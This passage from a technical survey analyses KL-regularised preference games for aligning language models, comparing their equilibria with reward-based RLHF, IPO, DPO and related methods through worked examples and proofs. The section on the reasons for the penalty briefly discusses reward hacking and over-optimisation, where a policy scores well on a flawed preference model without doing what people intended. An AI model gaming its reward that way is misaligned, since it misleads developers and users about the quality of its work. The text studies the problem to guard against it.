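Next, π* wins against any policy π' with probability at least 1/2 − τ KL(π', π_ref). The divergence is at most log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in the reference policy, so τ KL(π', π_ref) vanishes as τ approaches zero. Any limit point of π* therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent, which makes it an original equilibrium. By the inequality above, no other original equilibrium is closer to the reference. Only one original equilibrium can be closest, because these equilibria form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex, so π* must converge to it.

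The cycle has only one original equilibrium, the uniform mixture, and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.24 nats. The values in the last column of the table rise towards 0.24 but never exceed it.

We need an example with ties to show how the reference policy determines which equilibrium is selected. Suppose labellers find A and A' equally good, 70% of them prefer either one to B, and the reference policy gives A, A' and B probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Every mixture of A and A' is an equilibrium of the original game. But A and A' have the same win rate against any opponent, so π* keeps them in the reference policy's ratio of two to one at every τ. As τ approaches zero, π* approaches 2/3 for A and 1/3 for A'. If the reference policy is uniform, the nearest original equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy, since KL divergence from the uniform policy is a constant minus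 the entropy.

When τ is positive, π* is only approximately an equilibrium of the original game. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) therefore define separate duality gaps for the regularised and original games in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. With τ = 0.02 in the cycle, π* has a gap of zero in the regularised game, but y3 beats it 52% of the time, so its single-policy gap in the original game is 0.02. Researchers disagree about whether training should try to close the gap in the original game by removing the regularisation.

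### Responses the reference policy never produces

If π_ref(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero for every τ, and the limit is an equilibrium among the remaining responses only. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the same observation in a footnote to *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treating such cases as having a smaller set of candidates.

The smaller set can have a very different equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy in the cycle gives y1 and y2 probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and never gives y3. Then no remaining response beats y1, and as τ approaches zero, the equilibrium policy's probability of giving y1 approaches one, although two thirds of annotators prefer y3 to y1.

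Language models usually give every response a positive probability, because softmax outputs are always positive. But a very small probability has nearly the same effect as zero unless τ is also very small. If the reference policy gives y3 one time in a million, the limit as τ → 0 is again the uniform mixture, but at τ = 0.02 the equilibrium gives y3 less than 1% of the time. A low τ therefore does little to introduce good responses that the starting model almost never writes.

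### Testing the reasons for the penalty

The most common argument for the penalty is that the preference model is reliable only near the data it was trained on. Ye and colleagues call such a model "locally" accurate. Training it on responses from the initial policy improves its judgement of similar responses, but it often does badly on others. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model with unlimited data and capacity would not depend on which policy produced the training responses. They accept that a real one may, because its accuracy for a given kind of response depends on how many examples of that kind were collected. Lee and colleagues say that maximising an observed preference without a penalty often leads to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people intended), less varied output and invented content.

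A small KL divergence does protect against this. Suppose the preference model's error on each response lies between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error under a policy π can exceed the average error under π_ref by at most

√(KL(π, π_ref)/2).

For the cycle at τ = 0.1, where K is 0.09, this bound is about 0.21. At 2 nats it is 1, which rules out nothing. Trained language models can diverge much further. Ye and colleagues cite training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio of the two policies' probabilities exceeded exp(25). If the KL divergence were also 25 nats, then by K ≤ 0.5/τ the policy could be an equilibrium only if τ were 0.02 or less. At that distance the penalty alone guarantees very little, and the argument from reliability depends on the preference model generalising well.

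Ye and colleagues reach a similar view by studying how to learn from preference data. They expect severe over-optimisation, even with the KL penalty, from the obvious method of fitting a preference model to a fixed dataset and computing the regularised equilibrium for that model. The resulting policy would do well according to the fitted model but badly according to real preferences. Their method adds a deliberately cautious estimate of the preferences.

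The argument also assumes that π_ref is close to the source of the data. Munos and colleagues list the policy that generated the training responses as one possible reference. But developers often train on comparisons of another model's responses, so staying near the starting model does not always mean staying near the data. The distance of 456.4 nats between two Gemma models comes from such a case, in which Ye and colleagues used the larger model to collect data for training the smaller one. If people judge each new response directly, there is no fitted model that could be wrong, and the case for the penalty depends on the labellers' mistakes.

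The penalty is also meant to keep the policy near one that developers already know is safe. But KL divergence is an average, so it only weakly constrains rare behaviour. If the reference policy produces a harmful response once in a million times, another policy could do so about 9.5% of the time and still be within 1 nat of it.

The equilibrium would move towards harmful responses only if the preference model favoured them. If the model correctly ranks them low, the log-ratio formula makes them rarer than under the reference policy. The penalty matters when the model is wrong, because the 1/τ bound then limits how common they can become. With τ = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 2.7 in a million. With τ = 0.1 it can rise to about 2%, and with τ = 0.02 there is no useful limit. The safety argument is therefore sound for a large τ, but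 a large τ also leaves little room for improvement.

Ye and colleagues count the randomness of π* as an advantage and note that this randomness depends on a suitable initial model. It can also be negligible when τ is small. In the two-response example with a 70% majority, A's odds are 7.4 to 1 at τ = 0.1, but about 485 million to 1 (exp(20)) at τ = 0.01.

The penalty can even make a policy less random, as it does in the cycle. The most common response there has probability 1/3 without the penalty and 0.6 with τ = 0.1, because the reference policy was already lopsided. The penalty rewards similarity to the reference policy, so it produces variety only if the reference policy is varied.

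Together, these tests support the view that the penalty protects against errors in the preference model when τ is fairly large. The penalty is also mathematically useful because it makes the equilibrium unique and its strong convexity allows faster rates of learning from data.

### When the win-rate guarantee becomes empty

A low τ weakens this protection, but it strengthens the guarantee on win rates. Consider a rival that always gives the same response y. Its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/π_ref(y)), so the inequality for π* becomes

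P(π*≻y) ≥ 1/2 + τK − τ log(1/π_ref(y)).

The right-hand side falls below zero, and the guarantee becomes empty, once log(1/π_ref(y)) exceeds 0.5/τ + K. This threshold is 5 nats plus K at τ = 0.1 and 62.5 nats plus K at τ = 0.008. Long responses can easily pass either threshold, because the log-probabilities of their tokens add up. At an average of half a nat per token, a response reaches 62.5 nats after 125 tokens, or a few sentences.

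When the guarantee rules nothing out, π* could lose to y almost every time and still be the equilibrium. For example, suppose every labeller prefers y to anything else π* produces, π_ref(y) is exp(−100), τ is 0.008 and K is 10 nats. The log-ratio formula then gives π*(y) = exp(−100 + 62.5 + 10), or about one in a trillion, so in practice nobody would see the response.

A single long response is a harsh test, though, because any particular text of that length is improbable. Testing against a kind of response is usually more informative. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt include a worked example, and let the rival be the reference policy restricted to those responses. Its divergence from the full reference policy is log 100, about 4.6 nats, whatever the length of the responses. The guaranteed win rate against this rival is at least 46% with τ = 0.008, but only 4% plus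 τK with τ = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful at low τ against styles that the reference policy already uses occasionally.

### The quantal response reading

Zhou and colleagues, like Horwitz and colleagues, call π* a quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines this as a fixed point of a process in which players choose according to relative expected payoffs and assume that the others do the same. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) describe it as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium that allows for noisy optimisation.

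We can obtain π* from such a process exactly. Let a player give each response the score

P(y≻π*) + τ log π_ref(y) + τ g(y),

where each g(y) is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, the same noise that produces the Bradley–Terry model. The player then picks the response with the highest score. The probability of picking y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π*)/τ), which is the fixed-point equation. On this reading τ is the size of the noise, and the reference policy is a handicap that a response must overcome to be chosen often. The reading is an interpretation. A language model that samples from π* is not making mistakes, because π* is precisely the best policy once we count the penalty.

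McKelvey and Palfrey also found that, in the logit version, the equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. In generic games (those without special coincidences such as exact ties), they found that this selects a unique Nash equilibrium. The preference game has a unique limit even with ties, because its players are symmetric and the reference policy determines which Nash equilibrium is the limit.

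Haile and colleagues add a warning about the concept as a theory of behaviour. Even under strong prior restrictions on the unobserved errors, they show, quantal response equilibrium can account for any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game (one in which players choose without seeing each other's choices). Testing the concept therefore takes further assumptions. The KL penalty supplies one by fixing the exact form of the noise. But a similar freedom returns through the reference policy. Take any policy q that gives every response some probability, and set

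π_ref(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−P(y≻q)/τ).

Then q satisfies the fixed-point equation and is the regularised equilibrium. For instance, in the cycle with τ = 0.1, a reference policy of roughly (0.28, 0.03, 0.69) makes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) the equilibrium.

A policy is not good merely because it is the equilibrium of a regularised preference game. Calling it the equilibrium means something only when we know τ and have independent reasons for the choice of reference policy. We have such reasons when the reference is a fine-tuned model that developers have tested, but not when it was chosen afterwards to justify a result.

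### A penalty or a limit

A developer could cap divergence at some limit B instead of penalising it. Both players could then choose any policy with KL(π, π_ref) ≤ B, and the payoff would be the win rate alone. In an appendix, Gölz and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same solutions, a result they describe as standard.

The policy π* is an equilibrium of the limited game with B = K because it is guaranteed to win at least half the time against any policy whose divergence is no greater than its own. Conversely, at an equilibrium of the limited game with B > 0, each player is maximising a linear function subject to a convex constraint. By the theory of Lagrange multipliers, the same policy remains optimal when a fixed penalty per nat of divergence replaces the constraint. By symmetry, the same penalty works for both players, and this penalty is τ. Gölz and colleagues use 2P −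 1 as the payoff, which doubles all differences in win rate, so their penalty weight is 2τ.

In the cycle, a limit of 0.09 nats corresponds to τ = 0.1. A limit above 0.24 nats allows the uniform mixture, so the constraint has no effect and the corresponding τ is zero. In general, the τ that matches a given limit depends on the preferences and is not known in advance.

The proof deals with one prompt. With many prompts, the choice between a penalty and a limit on divergence matters in practice. A single τ allows more divergence on prompts where labellers have clear preferences. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. With τ = 0.1, a 70% majority for A raises A's probability to 88%, at a divergence of 0.33 nats, while a 51% majority raises it only to 52.5%. A limit of 0.33 nats on each prompt would raise A to 88% in both cases. The penalty is more sensible here, since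 a 51% majority may just be an error in the data. A limit on the average divergence over all prompts would also avoid the problem, because it applies the same penalty weight to every prompt.

### Other penalties

Lee and colleagues list several penalties that researchers use besides the KL divergence. An entropy penalty encourages exploration, a mixture of KL divergences can make the output more diverse and less biased, the chi-squared divergence provably reduces over-optimisation, and Tsallis entropy can produce policies that use only a few responses.

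Two of these are the KL penalty in another form. Penalising low entropy is the same as using a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. A uniform policy is a poor reference for text because a random string of tokens is almost always gibberish. A weighted sum of KL penalties towards several reference policies equals, up to a constant, one KL penalty towards their normalised weighted geometric mean. This mean excludes any response that at least one of the policies never produces. In both cases the fixed-point equation still holds with a different π_ref.

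The chi-squared divergence changes more. It is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses, minus 1. Maximising the win rate minus τ times this quantity gives a best response in which the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is

(P(y≻π') − c)/(2τ),

or zero if that is negative, where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now grows in proportion to the win rate, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. With τ = 0.1, the ratios of two responses can differ by at most 5, compared with a possible factor of 22,000 under KL. (The same τ does not mean the same strictness under different penalties, but the contrast between linear and exponential growth remains.) The chi-squared penalty therefore gives much less scope for exploiting an error in the preference model.

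Chi-squared regularisation also has drawbacks. Some responses can lose all their probability. A policy that always gives y has a chi-squared divergence of 1/π_ref(y) − 1 from the reference policy, so the win-rate guarantee against rare responses fails much sooner than under KL regularisation. With τ = 0.008, the guarantee is vacuous when 1/π_ref(y) exceeds 63.5 plus the divergence of π* itself.

With any strongly convex penalty, the value of the game is still 1/2, and the equilibrium is still unique and the same for both players. Lee and colleagues show that fast learning rates also still hold. The exponential fixed-point formula and the bound of 1/τ on log-ratios are specific to the KL penalty. The average-utility guarantee for the limited game also covers a limit on chi-squared divergence because, as Gölz and colleagues point out, their proof requires only that the permitted policies form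 a closed convex set.

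## How the game differs from reward maximisation and from other preference objectives

Reward-based RLHF uses the same KL penalty as the preference game, so the differences between them come from the payoff and the opponent.

### When the game becomes ordinary RLHF

The game's payoff is the probability that y1 beats y2. Suppose we use the log-odds of that probability instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

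log(P(y1≻y2)/P(y2≻y1)) = R(y1) − R(y2),

and the objective separates into

[E R(y1) − τ KL(π1, π_ref)] − [E R(y2) − τ KL(π2, π_ref)].

π1 appears only in the first bracket and π2 only in the second. The max-player maximises the first bracket, and the min-player minimises the total by maximising the second. Each player therefore solves the ordinary reward-based problem without needing to know the other's policy, and both arrive at π_R. Ye and colleagues point out this reduction and say they kept the probability as the payoff mostly for historical reasons.

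They also describe their framework as strictly more general than the reward-based one. This holds for the preference model, since Bradley–Terry is a special case of P, but not quite for the objective, because reward-based RLHF is a special case of the game only when the payoff is the log-odds.

The log-odds payoff would also work for preferences that no reward can represent. Swapping the two responses reverses its sign, so the game would still be symmetric, with a value of 0 instead of 1/2. But log-odds have no upper limit. A 70% majority gives a payoff of 0.85, a 99.9% majority gives 6.9, and a unanimous preference gives an infinite payoff. The bound of 1/τ on differences between log-ratios would no longer hold, and a few overconfident predictions by the preference model could determine the equilibrium.

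The same τ also has a different effect under each payoff. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, a 70% majority for A over B gives A odds of 7.4 to 1 in the preference game. With the log-odds payoff, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. When two responses are almost equally preferred, the log-odds z of the preference is small and σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so the preference game behaves roughly like reward-based RLHF with a KL penalty weight four times as large. In this example, RLHF with a weight of 0.4 gives odds of 8.3 to 1.

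### Different optima under the Bradley–Terry model

When the payoff is the probability itself, J does not separate, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The benefit of a higher reward depends on the opponent. Once a response wins 99% of its comparisons, raising its reward further adds almost nothing to its win rate.

Without a penalty or other constraint, maximising reward and maximising win rate lead to the same response, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate against every opponent. The two objectives can lead to different policies when a penalty or constraint prevents the policy from always giving that response.

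Munos and colleagues construct a small example. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y2 beats y1 with probability 9/10 and y3 with probability 9/11, while y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3. Now suppose that a policy must give y1 exactly twice as often as y2. The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) then has the highest average reward, (log 9)/3 or about 0.73, compared with log 2 or about 0.69 for always giving y3. But always giving y3 beats it with probability

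(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99.

That margin is only half a percentage point, but other rewards can make it larger. With rewards of 0, log 1000 and log 9, the same mixture of y1 and y2 still has a higher average reward than y3 (2.30 against 2.20), yet y3 beats it 60% of the time. The mixture's average is high because y2 has a very large reward, but y2 appears only a third of the time, and the win rate counts each win once, however large the difference in reward.

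Munos and colleagues add that a KL penalty can impose such a constraint softly. In their illustration, the penalty applies only to the split between y1 and y2. For the full objective J, the exact win-rate formula for π* gives a more general result. Choose the penalty weight in reward-based RLHF so that its solution π_R has the same divergence from the reference policy as π*. Then

P(π*≻π_R) = 1/2 + τ KL(π_R, π*).

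π* beats the reward-based policy π_R unless the two are identical, but π_R has the higher average reward because it maximises reward among all policies at the same KL distance from the reference policy. Neither result shows that one policy is better for people. A Bradley–Terry reward is estimated from how consistently labellers choose one response over another, and people can choose very consistently even when little is at stake.

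### Playing against a fixed opponent

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses win rates, but the opponent μ does not change. The objective is to maximise

P(π≻μ) − τ KL(π, π_ref).

The solution is the best response to μ, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻μ)/τ). As Horwitz and colleagues write it, the IPO loss averages, over pairs of responses y and y', the square of

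log[π(y)π_ref(y')/(π(y')π_ref(y))] − [P(y≻μ) − P(y'≻μ)]/τ.

The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, and the loss is zero exactly at the solution. The pairs can come from any distribution that covers all the responses without changing the solution, but changing μ does change it. If μ is the policy itself instead of a fixed opponent, the loss is zero only at the regularised equilibrium, so online versions of IPO can serve as equilibrium solvers.

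A policy optimised against a fixed opponent may do well only against that opponent. Take the three-annotator cycle again, with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and let the reference policy be the opponent. The win rates of y1, y2 and y3 against it are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.55.

| τ | Best response to π_ref (y1, y2, y3) | Regularised equilibrium (y1, y2, y3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74, 0.12, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.22 |
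| 0.02 | 0.72, 0.00, 0.28 | 0.39, 0.27, 0.35 |
| 0.008 | 0.43, 0.00, 0.57 | 0.35, 0.31, 0.34 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

As τ approaches zero, IPO puts all the probability on y3, which has the highest win rate against the reference policy, even though y2 beats y3 two-thirds of the time. IPO nearly eliminates y2 because y2 does badly against the reference policy, which gives y1 60% of the time. It still measures win rates against the reference policy when the trained policy no longer resembles it. This is the right objective if a developer only cares whether the new model beats the old one, but it gives no protection against other opponents.

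### The hidden opponent in reward-based RLHF

Reward-based RLHF has a fixed opponent too, although its objective does not mention one. Suppose we fit a Bradley–Terry reward to an unlimited number of comparisons between responses drawn independently from a policy ρ. Munos and colleagues prove that, whatever the true preferences are, the fitted reward reproduces the win rate of each response against ρ:

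Σ_z ρ(z) σ(R(y) − R(z)) = P(y≻ρ).

The left-hand side increases with R(y), so a response gets a higher reward exactly when it has a higher win rate against ρ. Voting theorists call this win rate a Borda score. Gölz and colleagues, who credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) with noticing the connection, conclude that RLHF, IPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are equivalent when there is no penalty or limit on divergence. In the cycle, if the comparisons come from the reference policy, RLHF also ends up always giving y3 as the penalty goes to zero.

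The choice of ρ does not affect the fitted reward differences if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Munos and colleagues also prove that it does affect them if the model is incorrect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with incomplete data from a preference cycle. If the data contain comparisons of y1 with y2 and of y2 with y3, but none of y1 with y3, the fitted reward ranks y1 first. If the missing comparison is instead between y1 and y2, it ranks y2 first. The fitted reward can therefore rank different responses first for the same population, depending on which comparisons the developer collected.

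This can happen without a cycle. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. The majorities are transitive and A beats both B and C, so the original equilibrium always gives A. But if the data contain all pairs equally often, B gets the higher reward, because its average win rate is 66% compared with 54% for A. It is debatable which choice is better. A wins both of its comparisons, but B loses to A only narrowly, and almost everyone prefers B to C. One clear advantage of the equilibrium is that it would not change if near-copies of C were added to the data, whereas the reward of B would rise further.

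### What happens when the population is divided

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than the reward solution does. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is indifferent between the two responses in any other pair and chooses at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and each of the others makes up 1/3 + ε/2.

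If ε is small and positive, a reward model gives y1 a slightly higher reward than the others, so the reward-maximising policy always gives y1. If ε is small and negative, the policy always gives y2. The equilibrium hardly changes, giving y1 and y2 probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 probability 1/3 − ε. For example, if type 1 falls from 34.3% of the population to 32.3%, the reward-maximising policy switches from always giving y2 to always giving y1, while the equilibrium probability of each response changes by at most two percentage points.

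The jump depends on having no KL penalty. If the data contain all pairs equally often and ε is 0.01, the fitted rewards are approximately 0.01, −0.01 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, reward-based RLHF then gives the three responses probabilities of about 37%, 30% and 33%, which is also close to uniform. With τ = 0.001, it gives y1 a probability above 99.9%. The example therefore shows a risk of weak penalties, and an ordinary penalty removes most of that risk.

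The equilibrium can also jump. It changes smoothly here because the responses form a cycle, in which each response loses to another. With only two responses, the original equilibrium switches completely whenever the majority does. With a positive τ, both objectives change continuously, but they can still change very quickly when τ is small. The example therefore supports the game when there are several conflicting majorities, but provides little evidence about a population with two opposed camps.

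### How much average utility each objective can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask more generally how well users do on average under each method. They assume that each user gets a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 from each response, and that different users may have completely different utilities. A user prefers y to y' with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y'))), so each individual follows a Bradley–Terry model, but the population generally does not. The larger s is, the more reliably users choose the response with higher utility. Gölz and colleagues write s as β, which other papers use for the KL weight. Their analysis covers one prompt and lets the policy assign any probabilities to the responses.

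Distortion here is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited comparisons, of the best average utility of any permitted policy to the average utility of the policy the method produces. The table shows the bounds proved by Gölz and colleagues, simplified for large s.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based RLHF and DPO | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |
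| Preference game | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

The game's exact distortion is (s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)). If a user has a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible response over the best possible one, s is log 99, or about 4.6, and the distortion is 2.34. The equilibrium then achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. At the same s, the guarantee for reward-based RLHF without a KL limit is 18%. The game's bound also holds with KL regularisation, when the equilibrium is compared with policies that are no further from the reference.

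The proof for the game is short. The logistic function is curved, but over the relevant range it lies between straight lines. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy, let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s be its average slope between 0 and s. Then for any two policies,

P(π≻π') − 1/2 ≤ s[L U(π) − ℓ U(π')].

Let π' be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The argument does not require knowing which policy this is, because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy. The right-hand side therefore cannot be negative, so U(π') is at most L/ℓ times the utility of the equilibrium policy. The ratio L/ℓ is the distortion in the theorem.

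RLHF lacks this protection, because its reward model may fit the more common comparisons at the expense of an important one. In an example based on the construction by Gölz and colleagues, s = 4.6 and 96% of users get utility 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B. The other 4% get utility 1 from B and nothing from A or C. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons against C, and A wins 4.6%. So if nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C, the reward model gives B a higher reward than A, even though 96% of users prefer A.

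This does harm only if the policy cannot give C, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B nearly half the time each and almost never gives C. A limit of log 2 nats then allows almost any mixture of A and B but keeps C rare. RLHF chooses B, which has an average utility of 0.04, although A has 0.21. The preference game chooses A because 70% of users prefer it to B. With s = 10 and an even smaller minority, RLHF can lose a factor of about 500 in average utility.

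This construction needs training data that look very different from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, and their only lower bound for that case is the one that grows in proportion to s. They show that the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited, whatever the value of s, if the developer does not choose the two responses in each comparison independently. Developers often train on comparisons of another model's responses, so a mismatch between the data and the reference policy is plausible. Finding out how often it causes losses as large as those in the construction requires empirical evidence, because the theorem covers only the worst case.

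### Limits that apply to every method

The last row of the table gives a limit on what any method can achieve with this kind of data. Let s be 4.6 again. Suppose 10.5% of users get utility 1 from response A and nothing from the others, while the remaining users get nothing from A and 0.05 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak preference balance, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The average utility of A is 0.105, more than twice the 0.045 of any other response. But if each user makes only one comparison, the data are equivalent to fair coin tosses and can't distinguish A from the rest. A method can then do no better than guess, and when there are many responses, its average utility is lower than A's by a factor of about 2.34.

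If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect that the same people keep choosing A. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by a majority) no more than an equal share of the probability. Both reward-based RLHF and the preference game satisfy this condition. Getting past the limit would therefore require either a rule that sometimes gives a Condorcet loser more than an equal share, or information about how strongly people feel.

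Average utility is also a minimal standard. A policy can have high average utility and still give a minority nothing it wants. Gölz and colleagues call the standard necessary but not sufficient for a population with different preferences, and they leave open how to measure fairness.

### Whether a model should mix its responses

Munos and colleagues consider a mixture of responses better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* argues that randomness may be undesirable in applications that need consistent, reliable output.

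The objection is reasonable, and it shows that the argument from diversity is ambiguous. The mixture is diverse across many conversations, but each user sees only one draw from it. In the three-annotator cycle, every annotator receives their favourite response a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A model given the user's identity could return that user's favourite every time. The game's policy can do this only if the prompt contains information about the user.

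A fixed answer also has a drawback, because any single response in the cycle loses to another. The solutions to the regularised game and to reward-based RLHF both randomise whenever the reference policy does, so randomness does not distinguish the two methods. A developer can reduce the randomness after training by always taking the most likely response, but the deployed policy is then no longer the equilibrium, and the guarantee on win rates no longer applies.

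### Players who move in turn

In December 2025, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* proposed a game in which the players move in sequence. A Leader π gives a response y, and a Follower ω sees it before giving its own response y'. The objective is

max over π of min over ω of E[P(y≻y') + τ_F KL(ω, ω_ref)] − τ_L KL(π, π_ref),

with separate reference policies and penalty weights for the two players. Since the Follower knows y, we can solve its problem for each y and substitute the result. The Leader then faces an ordinary reward-based problem with the fixed reward

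R(y) = −τ_F log Σ_y' ω_ref(y'|y) exp(−P(y≻y')/τ_F).

If τ_F is very large, the Follower stays at its reference policy and R(y) is the win rate against that policy, as in IPO. If τ_F is close to zero, R(y) is the win rate of y against its strongest rival. So the self-reference in the fixed-point equation for π*, and the need to randomise between responses, both come from the players moving simultaneously. Without penalties, the Leader always has a single response that is optimal. Suppose 40% of annotators rank A above B above C, 35% rank B above C above A, and 25% rank C above A above B. The Leader always gives A, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A, because A wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. In the original simultaneous game, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

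The Follower is itself useful when a user can ask for another response, because it takes the previous answer into account, which independent sampling cannot do. In a cycle with equal groups, two independent draws from the equilibrium include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70%. A Leader's response followed by one from the Follower includes it 67% of the time, and a second response from the Follower completes the cycle, so the user is certain to see it.

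### Several opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, increase the number of players. They argue that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and covers only a narrow part of a diverse set of preferences. In their version, from September 2025, each of n players maximises

P(y_i ≻ all the other players' responses) − τ KL(π_i, π_ref),

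where the preference now compares one response with a whole group. With two players, each has the same incentives as in the regularised preference game. Wu and colleagues conclude from the equal treatment of the players that they all use the same policy at equilibrium. Symmetry does ensure that such an equilibrium exists, though by itself it does not rule out others in which the players differ. It also matters how we define a win against a group. If it means the average of the pairwise win rates, which is what their update rule uses, then at a symmetric equilibrium every opponent plays π*, the average is simply P(y≻π*), and the equation for π* is the same as with two players. More opponents may then make training steadier without changing its target. They change the target only if the group comparison contains something that pairwise comparisons do not, or if the players have different preference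 functions. Wu and colleagues also propose a version with several preference sources, which is closer to their original motivation, but they have no formal guarantees for it.

### Risk-sensitive players

Horwitz and colleagues change how the players value uncertain outcomes. In the standard game, the reward of a response is its average win rate, so a response that half the population loves and the other half hates can look the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. In their game, from May 2026, a risk measure 𝓡 replaces the average, and each player maximises

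E[𝓡(P(y≻y') over the opponent's responses y')] − τ KL(π, π_ref).

Their formula also includes the opponent's penalty, which does not affect the player's choice. One possible risk measure is the average of the worst half of the outcomes. Suppose one response wins 50% of the time against every opponent response, and another wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% against the rest. Both average 50%, but they score 0.5 and 0.1 on the risk measure. At τ = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds in favour of the steadier response by exp(4), or about 55.

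The two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, because each player's payoff is adjusted for its own risk of bad outcomes. Horwitz and colleagues show that much of the game's structure does not depend on the zero-sum property. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted score, so both players rank responses in the same way and have the same policy at equilibrium. A fixed-point equation still holds, with the risk-adjusted score in place of P(y≻π*). A strong enough KL penalty matters more here, though, because their measure of how strongly the game pulls players towards equilibrium is τ minus a term that depends on the risk measure.

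For a divided population, it matters which uncertainty the players guard against. The formula above covers variation among the opponent's responses, but does not by itself account for one group of annotators disliking a response. Horwitz and colleagues also allow a risk measure over groups, which makes the equilibrium sensitive to a group's dislike. They allow risk measures over prompts and the sampling of training pairs as well, which change the training but not the equilibrium for each prompt.

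### Uncertain preferences

A developer may instead doubt the preference function itself. Ye and colleagues handle this by giving the opponent a second choice. They first fit a preference function to the data and then collect every candidate function whose predictions on those data are close to the fitted one. The objective becomes

max over π1 of min over π2 and over P in the collection of J(π1, π2).

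The policy must now do well against every opponent under every set of preferences that the data have not ruled out. The opponent can still hold the value of the game to 1/2 by copying the policy, but it may push the value lower by also choosing unfavourable preferences. Suppose the data show only that between 30% and 70% of labellers prefer A to B. Without KL penalties, always giving A guarantees a win rate of just 30%, while giving each response half the time guarantees 40%, the highest possible guarantee. If the reference policy is uniform, this equal mixture is also the solution for every positive τ, so a cautious developer leaves the model unchanged on that prompt until more data arrive.

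## Proofs about computing the equilibrium

Suppose we know P exactly and can store a policy as a table with one probability for each response to a prompt. We still need an algorithm to find π*, because π* appears on both sides of the fixed-point equation. The algorithms below start from a policy, usually the reference policy, and update it repeatedly. They differ mainly in which opponent the policy faces at each step and how far one step can move the policy.

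### Why self-play can circle the equilibrium

The most direct approach replaces the current policy π_t with the best response to it:

π_next(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π_t)/τ).

If the policy stops changing, it satisfies the fixed-point equation and is π*, but it may never stop. In the three-annotator cycle with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.02, consider a current policy that nearly always gives y1. Against y1, y3 wins with probability 2/3 and y1 itself with probability 1/2. The difference of 1/6, divided by τ, is about 8.3, so the next policy is exp(8.3), or about 4,200, times as likely to give y3 as y1. After this policy, which nearly always gives y3, comes one that nearly always gives y2, and then the cycle returns to y1. All of these policies are far from the equilibrium, which is the uniform mixture.

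Starting close to the equilibrium does not help at this τ. Each step rotates a small deviation from the uniform mixture and multiplies its length by about 0.096/τ, so the policy spirals towards the equilibrium if τ is above 0.096 and away from it if τ is below.

Zhang and colleagues call the greedy method unstable because the next policy can be far from the current one. Taking smaller steps seems the obvious remedy, but in the game without penalties it isn't enough. Consider the update π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t)), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Let π_0 be an original equilibrium that gives every response some probability, as in the cycle. It wins exactly half the time against every policy, and the definition of KL divergence then gives

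KL(π_0, π_next) − KL(π_0, π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η[P(y≻π_t) − 1/2]).

The average of P(y≻π_t) − 1/2 under π_t is zero, so by Jensen's inequality the right-hand side cannot be negative. However small η is, the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium, and it moves away unless all the responses it uses are equally likely to beat π_t.

### Why an average policy is of little use

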